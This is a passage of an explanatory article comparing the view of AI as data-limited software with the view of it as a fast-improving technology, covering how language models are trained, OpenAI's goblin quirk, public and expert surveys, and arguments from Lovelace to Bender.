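# How the public and experts describe AI: software limited by its training data, or a fast-improving technology

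## How a language model is made and run

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, runs on language models. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece at a time. People explain these systems in two main ways. In the software view, AI is ordinary software that follows its programming, behaves in a fixed way and can be no better than its training data. In the rapid-progress view, the main thing to understand about AI is how fast its abilities are improving, and those abilities come from training at scale rather than from design.

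Both views are framings, or short accounts of what AI is that people use to predict what it will do and decide who is responsible for it. A manager who takes the software view will expect a system that handled last month's invoices correctly to handle next month's the same way, and will blame the programmers or the data if it does not. A manager who takes the rapid-progress view will expect next year's version to do work that this year's cannot, and will be less surprised by behavior that nobody asked for.

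Starting with GPT-5.1, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after that model's launch, and that the habit grew with later versions. Nobody at the company had planned it. The two framings account for this differently. On the software view, the natural explanation is that the model repeats what people gave it, either internet writing that had begun to mention goblins more often or an instruction from OpenAI that called for them. On the rapid-progress view, training at this scale produces behaviour that no one designs, and the goblins are a harmless case of it. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of where a model's behaviour comes from.

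### Written rules and learned weights

A programmer writes the rules in a tax calculator, such as charging 40 per cent on income above a certain threshold. When the calculator gives a wrong figure, somebody can find the line of code responsible and correct it.

*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, presents a complete language model in 200 lines of code, small enough to train on a laptop in about a minute. It trains on roughly 32,000 first names and then writes new ones. The code contains no rules for spelling names. It sets up 4,192 numbers, called weights, which start out random, and a loop that adjusts them. After a thousand rounds, the program produces names such as "kamon", "vialan" and "karia". Its output reflects the fact that "q" and "u" go together and that three consonants in a row are rare, but Karpathy points out that the model does not learn these patterns as explicit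 rules. Training adjusts the weights to values that make such names probable. Training the same code on a file of cities would produce a program that writes city names.

Commercial models have hundreds of billions of weights and much more code around them, but Karpathy maintains that none of these additions changes the core algorithm. The code does not have to be very long either. In *nanochat*, Willison describes another of Karpathy's projects, a small ChatGPT-style system that includes training and a web page for chatting in about 8,000 lines of code.

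A language model is, in one sense, software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, defines general-purpose AI systems as "software programmes" and says they learn patterns from data instead of relying on hand-written instructions. A developer therefore can't fix a fault by correcting a line of code, and has to change the data or the scoring and train the model again, or add something around the model to catch the fault. Inspecting the weights is of limited help. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges that the strategies its Claude models learn "arrive inscrutable to us", and that the company does not understand how the models do most of what they do.

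### One training step

Language models process text in units called tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this process with the phrase "So long and thanks for all". The model receives the first five words and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses a vocabulary of only four words.

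| Possible next word | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 |

The program turns scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. For "all", this gives 3.32 divided by 7.49, or 0.44.

The next word in the real sentence is "all", and the model gave it a probability of 0.44. The program measures the model's error by calculating the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. Here the loss is −ln(0.44), or 0.82. A probability of 1 would have given a loss of zero, a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6.

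To learn from the loss, the program works backwards through every calculation that produced it and finds whether raising each weight slightly would have made the loss larger or smaller. It then moves every weight a tiny distance in the direction that lowers the loss. The next time these five words come up, "all" might get 0.45 instead of 0.44. In the same step, the program does this for "long" after "So", for "and" after "So long", and, in a commercial training run, for millions of other tokens, so the change to any one weight is a compromise among all of them. The program doesn't store a copy of the sentence at any step. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains the next word.

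Karpathy's small model, which predicts the letters in names using an alphabet of 27 symbols, illustrates what a falling loss means. Random guessing gives a loss of about 3.3. After training, the loss is around 2.37, roughly the same as guessing at random among eleven letters. The model still cannot reliably predict the next letter in a name, but training has effectively narrowed the options by more than half.

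Jurafsky and Martin use a few sentences to show how predicting words could teach a model other things. A model that reliably predicts the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2" has learned a bit of mathematics, and one that correctly completes "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has learned a fact about literature. Their last example is "The professor said that he". If professors in the training text are mostly male, they will be mostly male in the model's predictions too. This is a simple example of the software view's point that a model is limited by its training data, and the point is strong at this stage of training.

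### Examples, ratings and automatic checks

Large-scale pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Pretraining produces what Karpathy calls "a document completer, not a chatbot". If given a question, the model may continue with more questions, as a web page might.

Post-training turns this into an assistant. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sorts the methods by what they teach: examples teach form, ratings teach taste, and checks by a program teach judgment. Training on examples works like pretraining, except that the documents are instructions paired with good responses. For ratings, developers collect pairs of replies to the same request, and people usually mark which one is better. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks how to embezzle money, and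 one reply declines while the other starts to explain fake expense reports. Training makes the first kind of reply more probable and the second less so.

Checking by a program is part of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training adjusts it towards those that scored higher. Developers can also use ratings as the score, often by training a second model to imitate the raters. For a mathematics problem, the model writes several attempts, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that got it right. For code, the program runs tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even with a correct answer to check against, developers still have to decide what to reward and by how much, since they may also care about style or length. An essay or a piece of advice often has no right answer to compare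 with, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have another language model score each reply against it. The training then depends heavily on how well that model scores the replies.

In reinforcement learning, unlike the earlier stages, the model trains on text it has just produced, though people supply the problems and the marking scheme. The claim that a model "can only repeat what people wrote" therefore describes pretraining much better than it describes reinforcement learning.

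Real training runs follow much the same order as this outline but have more stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an unusually open model, describes pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code, then a stage for handling long documents, then training with examples, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. Most developers keep some or all of their data and training methods private, even if they let anyone download their models' weights.

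Post-training alters the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. For this reason, Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that it is a mistake to think of post-training as a filter on top of a neutral model. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights that avoids certain political subjects. Some of its refusals come from filters in the official app and disappear when someone runs the model elsewhere. Others come from the weights, and outside groups had to retrain or edit the model to remove them.

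### What happens when someone uses it

After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. The model takes in the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" gets a high probability, and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" does. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is.

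A conversation changes the text the model is given but not its weights. Yet some chatbots seem to remember returning users. Lin explains this by distinguishing three places where information can be kept: in the weights, in the current text, or in storage outside the model. A chatbot that recalls allergies a user mentioned last month has probably saved a note in outside storage and added it to the current text.

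That store belongs to the product. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. Most products also have a system prompt, a text that the product places before the user's input without displaying it. Jurafsky and Martin mention a 1,700-word system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with instructions on topics from bullet points to weapons.

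Language models also use search and other tools through text. The model writes a query in an agreed format, and the surrounding program recognises it, runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from that text and can draw on facts that its weights never contained. Lin cites GeneGPT, a system that let a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. People call a product an agent when it runs this loop many times, planning and acting on the results.

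People write much of a modern AI product by hand, including the training code, the grading programs and rubrics, the system prompt, the filters and the connections to tools. They also choose the data. Training produces the weights, which give the model its grammar, its knowledge and most of its habits. "It does what its programmers told it to do" is therefore a fair description of the filters but a misleading description of the weights.

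### Judging a framing by its predictions

Arguments about AI often distinguish generalisation, which means doing well on cases that were not in the training data, from memorisation, which means reproducing training data word for word or nearly so. Karpathy's model generalises when it writes "karia", a plausible name that it made up. Writing "emma", which is in the training file, would not prove memorisation, because a model that had learned the patterns in names could produce such a short name anyway. A long passage that matches a source exactly is much better evidence. Lin holds that memorisation should be judged case by case, and that most output recombines patterns from many sources.

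Lin also argues that phrases such as "stochastic parrots" (for systems that stitch words together without reference to meaning) began as limited points about particular features. They became misleading when people used them as complete accounts of what AI is or could become. Phrases that make models sound like minds mislead in the same way. Both kinds of phrase describe something real, so people can use either to explain almost anything a model has already done. A better test of a framing is whether it helps people predict what a model will do.

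The goblins are a fair test case because OpenAI checked the explanations against what they implied. "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. If the habit had come from a broad internet trend, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT. Nerdy's system prompt included an instruction to be playful, which suggests that the prompt led to the mentions. In that case, they should have stopped when the prompt was removed. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5, which never launched with it, mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor.

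OpenAI attributed the habit to a reward used in reinforcement learning. This score, meant to encourage the nerdy style, favoured replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets that the company examined. The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's replies probably went back into training as examples, which would have reinforced the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's example data found many mentions of goblins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This is the company's own account of data that outsiders cannot inspect, and it does not explain why the reward favoured creatures. However, it passed checks that the other two explanations failed.

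OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. For its coding tool, Codex, the company resorted to a written rule. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the system prompt twice included an instruction never to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

Neither view would have helped much in finding the cause. Someone with the software view can fairly say that people designed the reward and that the training data contained goblins, but would have looked on the internet or in the prompt first. Someone with the rapid-progress view would have been right that nobody designed the habit, but would not have known where to look.

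## What surveys show about public and expert views

### What people think happens when a chatbot answers

Most Americans seem to think that a chatbot retrieves answers that were already written. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026) analyzed the full dataset in *How do people think AI works?* and found that 45% thought the system was looking up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background wrote each reply. Only 28% said it guesses what words should come next, which matches how language models work. The pollsters weighted the sample to match the adult population and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points.

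Databases and scripts are ordinary software, so two-thirds of the respondents picked a form of the software view. Their answers about training were somewhat more accurate. Asked how AI systems learn to write, 39% said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% said programmers wrote down rules for how to write, and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions.

Some of the wrong answers are partly true. Post-training does use prepared questions and answers, and a chatbot with web search does look things up before it replies. The belief that programmers wrote the rules has no similar basis in fact. Older respondents were more likely to hold it, and the youngest adults were the most likely to answer correctly.

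Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct misconceptions about how they work. About 30% of the sample used them at least sometimes, and 42% had never tried one. Among regular users, 27% knew that the system predicts words and 44% chose the database answer, almost the same as in the whole sample. Users also did no better on the meaning of "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. 49% of them knew it, against 52% of non-users, a gap too small to be meaningful. Of the whole sample, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind. It makes some sense that using chatbots doesn't help, because a fluent reply looks the same on the screen whether it came from a database or a calculation.

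Mishra worries that people who think AI looks up its answers will trust them too much. That is plausible, since a database doesn't normally invent an entry it lacks. But people also know that databases contain mistakes, so they can blame a false answer on bad data and still believe that AI looks up its answers.

### "Can only do what humans tell them to do"

A second survey shows that most Americans know chatbots make mistakes, however they think the technology works. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a polling company's online survey of 2,519 US adults between 7 and 16 October 2025. It found that 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, and 67.6% rejected the idea that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. Just over half had seen an AI give a wrong answer that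 sounded real, but only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Mishra's figures on hallucination may look worse because fewer people know the term than know that AI makes things up.

The same survey, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, comes closest to polling the software view directly. Respondents rated the statement that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". In response, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed, 33.3% disagreed, and 25.2% took neither side.

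The statement has at least three meanings, so this result does not show that four in ten Americans hold the software view. It could mean that a chatbot acts only when a user types a request, which was true of most chatbots most people had used by then. It could also mean that the system has no aims of its own, or that programmers specified its behaviour in advance. The third meaning is the software view, and it is false of the model's weights. A respondent who knows how training works could agree with the first meaning and reject the third. Respondents had also just read a short description of generative AI as "a tool" that learns patterns from existing data and can produce original creations, which may have pushed answers in either direction.

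Other items in the survey have similar problems. Some 65.3% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. Taken literally, this treats the system as an agent that can answer for itself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only follows orders. But many respondents may have been thinking of the company behind the system. Only 22.3% thought these systems can make the right decisions without human supervision.

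Wording this loose is still useful for comparisons. If Eom and colleagues put the same statement to a new sample in 2027 and agreement fell to 25%, how people see AI would have changed, even if nobody could tell which meaning of the statement they no longer agreed with.

### Brains, calculators and search engines

Fixed answers also limit people to categories the researchers chose. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, let people supply their own. In twelve of the months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They asked each participant for the best metaphor for how AI works, in the form "AI is like...", and a reason for it. The researchers discarded answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's and ended up with 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group these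 by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into 20.

The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife, and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), and an assistant and a robot (8% each). The tool, the search engine, the computer (7%), the library (5%) and the mirror (4%) roughly match the software view, because they describe something that holds or processes what people put into it. Together they make up about 35% of the metaphors. Metaphors of growth are much rarer. A child that learns, a lifeform that spreads and a force that will shape the future total 11%, and that last group includes someone who called AI a tech fad. However, the question was about how AI works, and one about where AI is heading would surely have drawn more metaphors of growth.

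A brain fits neither framing well. It isn't ordinary software, but calling AI a brain implies nothing about how fast it is improving.

The metaphors became warmer and more human-like over the period. To measure human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would be more probable than "it" in place of "AI". The teacher metaphor counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human-likeness rose by 34%. Teachers, friends and assistants became more common as metaphors, while computers and search engines became less common. Warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy the metaphors make AI sound, rose by 41%.

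Perceived competence fell by 8%, even though the models were improving during this period. People were coming to see AI as more like a person but slightly less able, which is some evidence that seeing AI as human-like and seeing it as fast-improving are separate views. However, the scoring of warmth and competence is crude. It compares the wording of a metaphor with lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words, and it gave "Shoddy thief" a positive score for warmth.

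People who chose warm and competent metaphors trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Trust was linked to these metaphors about as strongly as to how often a person used AI tools. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more, while those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, frequency of use and the date explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. The study does not establish whether people trust AI because it seems like a friend or call it a friend because it has been useful.

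Women, non-white participants and older participants gave more human-like metaphors, while men were more likely to mention computers and search engines. People over 38 were more likely than younger people to describe AI as a friend. In Mishra's data, older people were also more likely to think that programmers wrote the rules.

Experts and the public may describe AI in similar ways. *Reflection of Its Creators* (Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, conducted for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both groups described AI by comparing it with people, using the traits they thought set humans apart. Both also thought its ethics depended on who makes it and who uses it. The study found that the two groups had similar perceptions but expressed them slightly differently. Its 45 interviews can show that experts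 and laypeople share these ideas, but not how common the ideas are.

### What a different description changes

In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether descriptions of language models change what people believe about them (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, 2026). They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge to watch one of three videos or no video. The videos lasted under five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how language models learn from data. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they work, another presented them as tools and explained what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities,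 such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. It raised ratings for thinking (5.00 versus 4.47) and emotion (2.15 versus 1.62), but not for bodily states such as tiredness. The increase remained when the researchers left out the capacities the video had mentioned. The machine and tool videos did not change ratings compared with watching no video. The most likely explanation is that most participants already thought of language models as something like machines or tools.

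People who had watched the tool video trusted the models' output more than people who had watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31), even though the companion video made chatbots seem most like minds.

The follow-up in August 2025 showed that beliefs are easier to shift than conduct. Chen and colleagues gave 604 new participants eight hard factual questions, each with an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. Some of the answers contradicted themselves. One said that divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that the authorities have banned diving there. Participants accepted Theta's answers about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. But those who had watched the machine video accepted fewer of the self-contradictory answers, 57% compared with 62% across all participants.

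The new participants also rated the models' capacity for thought lower than the first group had, 5.22 against 5.58 on the items the two studies shared, even though newer models had come out in the nine months between them. Chen and colleagues suggest that familiarity may be the reason. None of the videos presented AI as a technology that is improving fast, so this research did not test the effect of hearing that description.

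### Pace and impact

People answer questions about AI's pace and consequences very differently from questions about how it works. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% said AI is advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one.

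In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked the same sample what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only 8% named robots or science fiction. About half the sample used chatbots themselves, up from a third in 2024.

People who say AI is advancing "too quickly" are judging what would be desirable, so their answer doesn't show how fast they believe it is improving. Someone who thinks chatbots have barely changed might still give that answer because companies are putting them into schools and hospitals too soon. Even so, the 63% figure is hard to reconcile with a public that sees AI as just another piece of software, since few people would say that software such as spreadsheets is advancing too quickly.

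Americans' concern about AI rose sharply after ChatGPT launched and has stayed level since 2023. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after the launch, to 52% in August 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. But more Americans now expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, 71% compared with 64% in 2024. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of that age group has been.

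Americans may not be typical. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, compare Pew's US results with its surveys in 24 other countries and find that concern is lower in many of them. That comparison covers how people feel about AI, but the polls, metaphors and experiments described above on what people think AI is all come from the United States. Cheng and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their own work. People in India or Brazil could well picture a chatbot's workings differently.

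### Holding both framings at once

Many people must hold both views of AI, though the two are often presented as rival camps. In the Wisconsin survey, 41.5% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, and 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. These add up to 111%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 11% agreed with both statements. If the two answers were independent, the overlap would be about 29%.

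A similar calculation can combine results from two surveys, though with more risk of error. Two-thirds of the Searchlight sample thought a chatbot retrieves stored text, and 63% of Pew's sample thought AI is advancing too quickly. If both polls describe the American public accurately, and opinion didn't shift much in the six months between them, at least 29% of adults believe both things.

A person can see AI as ordinary software and as fast-improving without being confused, because how a technology works and how quickly it changes are separate subjects. Someone can likewise regard a phone as ordinary electronics and still notice that phones have improved a great deal. Some of the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected combine the two ideas, such as "a robot that can learn over time". Combining them causes trouble only when someone has to make a prediction. For example, a person who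 thinks programmers write the rules will expect new abilities to arrive only when programmers add them.

### Disagreement among experts

Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public is. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs overall (39% compared with 64%), but more likely to expect fewer truck drivers (62% compared with a third).

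Those experts had written for or spoken at at least one of 21 AI conferences and chose to reply. Their views differed by gender and workplace. Among the men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women. Six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies.

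A more technical dispute is whether current methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed the research community for a 2025 report on the future of the field. The 475 respondents were 67% academic and 19% corporate, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Of these respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Coverage such as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presented the result as a judgment on chatbots, although the question was about current approaches in general.

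Respondents to that survey also chose which themes to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% comes from about 150 to 170 people who were interested enough to answer. The figure also dates from spring 2025 at the latest, and another year and a half of new models has come out since. It is good evidence that doubt was widespread among academics at that time, but weak evidence of what researchers believe now.

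Newer figures come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) aims to map the full range of views among experts, including computer scientists and economists, and the general public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly every kind of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost.

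In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's best guess for the date is 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. That 26-year range mostly reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty, and disagreement between experts adds to that uncertainty.

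These forecasts don't contradict the AAAI result. A researcher can think that scaling today's methods won't lead to AGI and still expect AGI by 2050, because 24 years is a long time to find better methods. The 76% figure reflects doubt about only one route to AGI, so people who quote it as proof that AI is nearing its limits are reading too much into it.

The institute also asked the panel how important AI will be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Many of the panel had answered the same question in summer 2025.

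| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected level, 2025 | 7.86 | 7.50 | 7.18 |
| Average expected level, 2026 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Median date for AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

On average, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates, while the public hardly changed theirs. But 11% of participants lowered their forecast by more than one level, compared with 15% who raised it by that much. The panel's public members may be unusual, because at 42% they are much more hopeful than the people Pew polls, although differences in the questions may account for part of that gap.

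Superforecasters expected the fastest progress and the public the slowest, with nine years between their median dates for eight-hour tasks. The panel also made a short-range forecast using the same measure, the evaluation group METR's rating of software tasks by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

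## The case for seeing AI as software limited by its data

People who take the software view usually make four claims about an AI system: it does only what people programmed it to do; it is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input; it cannot go beyond its training data; and its faults come from bad data or bad code. Each claim can be true without the others, and the view's best-known defenders hold only some of them.

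### How the claims come apart

A program can do exactly what its programmer wrote without being deterministic. For example, a program that picks lottery numbers from electrical noise will not pick the same numbers twice except by luck. Karpathy's name generator, by contrast, will produce the same list of names on every run if someone fixes its random choices in advance, although nobody wrote a rule that "u" follows "q".

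A tax calculator has no training data, so the claim about going beyond training data doesn't apply to it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. People programmed the rules of chess and the aim of winning, but AlphaZero found moves that no one had shown it.

The claim that AI's faults come from bad data or bad code is harder to assess, because people can stretch its terms. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward that happened to favour them. The reward was neither a false document in the training data nor a bug in the usual sense. Someone could keep the claim by calling the reward a kind of code, but then "bad data or bad code" would cover every fault a computer can have, and the claim would no longer help anyone find the cause.

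### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. Her *Notes by the Translator*, published with it, contain the classic statement of the software view. In the last note, she warned readers against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

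Lovelace allowed that a computer might produce something new. In an earlier note, she supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in a form it could work on. In the lines after the famous sentence, which Libarynth's *the analytical engine* quotes, she predicted that putting formulas into a form fit for the engine would throw many scientific subjects "into new lights". But she denied that the engine had any power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths", meaning that it could not reach mathematics that nobody knew how to make it reach.

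Lovelace's sentence describes the training program well but the trained model badly because of the words "know how to". Programmers know how to order a computer to adjust billions of weights until its predictions improve, but no programmer knows how to write down the rules that the weights end up following.

Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. He thought her objection falsely assumed that someone who knows a set of facts also knows everything that follows from them. Even a programmer who wrote every line of a program may have to run it to find out what it does.

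That doesn't refute Lovelace, since a program can surprise its author and still do only what the author ordered. Turing's ideas about learning are a stronger objection to her view. He proposed building a machine that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. This is a fair description of reinforcement learning today, where nobody knew how to order the particular behaviour that results.

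### Garbage in, garbage out

Babbage recalled in his memoirs that two members of Parliament had asked him whether his machine would give the right answers if someone put in the wrong figures. Under the computing rule "garbage in, garbage out", it would not. The phrase goes back at least to 1957, when it appeared in a newspaper article about US Army mathematicians.

A bad output doesn't prove that the input was bad, though many people infer this from the rule that bad input gives bad output. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a counterexample in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). In 2013, workers at a German construction company photocopied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. The plan was correct, but the copy gave all three rooms as 14.13. To save space, the copier stored a single image for regions that looked alike,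 and it had treated the three labels as matching.

Engineers call this lossy compression, in which the machine throws away part of the original and later fills the gap with an approximation. Chiang asks readers to imagine squeezing all the text on the web into a hundredth of the space by keeping statistical patterns in place of the words. Searching the result would return the gist of what the web contains but never an exact quotation. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like this, and that its hallucinations are like the copier's labels, plausible replacements for what the compression threw away. On this account, a model is limited by its data, but its false answers need not come from false data, because a model trained only on true sentences would still make things up.

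Chiang also considers how this comparison could fail. The best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built ChatGPT, had not done so. It was nearly always right with two-digit numbers but right only 10% of the time with five-digit ones, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1. Few of the sums it got right appear anywhere on the web, so it had not just memorised them either. Chiang concluded that it had a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

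Chiang wrote that the comparison to a blurry image would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input. One sign would be a company's willingness to train a new model on text from an old one, which Chiang suspected would take a major breakthrough. Developers now do train models on model-written text, in reinforcement learning and elsewhere, though they usually select or score that text first, a step that copying a copy doesn't include. Even so, by Chiang's test, the comparison fits the chatbots of early 2023 better than it fits current models.

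### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, argued against building ever larger language models. They wanted developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost first, and to select and document their training data instead of taking in everything on the web. They warned that internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints, and that the more of it a company collects, the harder it becomes for anyone to know what is in it.

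A short passage in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how probably they combine, without reference to meaning. The paper argues that the only meaning in the resulting text is what the reader supplies. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, so the most famous phrase of the software view contradicts the claim that AI is deterministic, and it doesn't imply that programmers wrote the model's replies.

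Bender and another linguist, Alexander Koller, had set out the reasoning a year earlier in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick.

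One reply is that an octopus that had listened to millions of conversations about bears and sticks might give very good advice. Bender could accept this and still insist that the octopus would mean nothing by that advice. But the two sides would then no longer disagree about what the system can do, and the parrot comparison would do little to help predict which questions a model will get right.

Sympathetic readers also doubt parts of the passage. Salvaggio (2026) goes through it line by line in *🎯🦜* and finds it hardest to accept that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the reader's state of mind", because a whole industry adjusts these systems to suit an imagined reader. The passage also says that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, although much of the web consists of people doing just that. Salvaggio answers that the data preserve people's words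 but not their intentions. A chatbot connected to a live timetable can correctly report that a train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, since the timetable reaches the model as more text.

In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the argument from language models to the industry that sells them. They treat "AI" as a marketing term, prefer the term "automation", and call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". They advise asking what a product automates, what goes into it and what comes out. These questions are useful for any software, even to someone who disagrees with Bender and Hanna about meaning.

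### The critics in 2026

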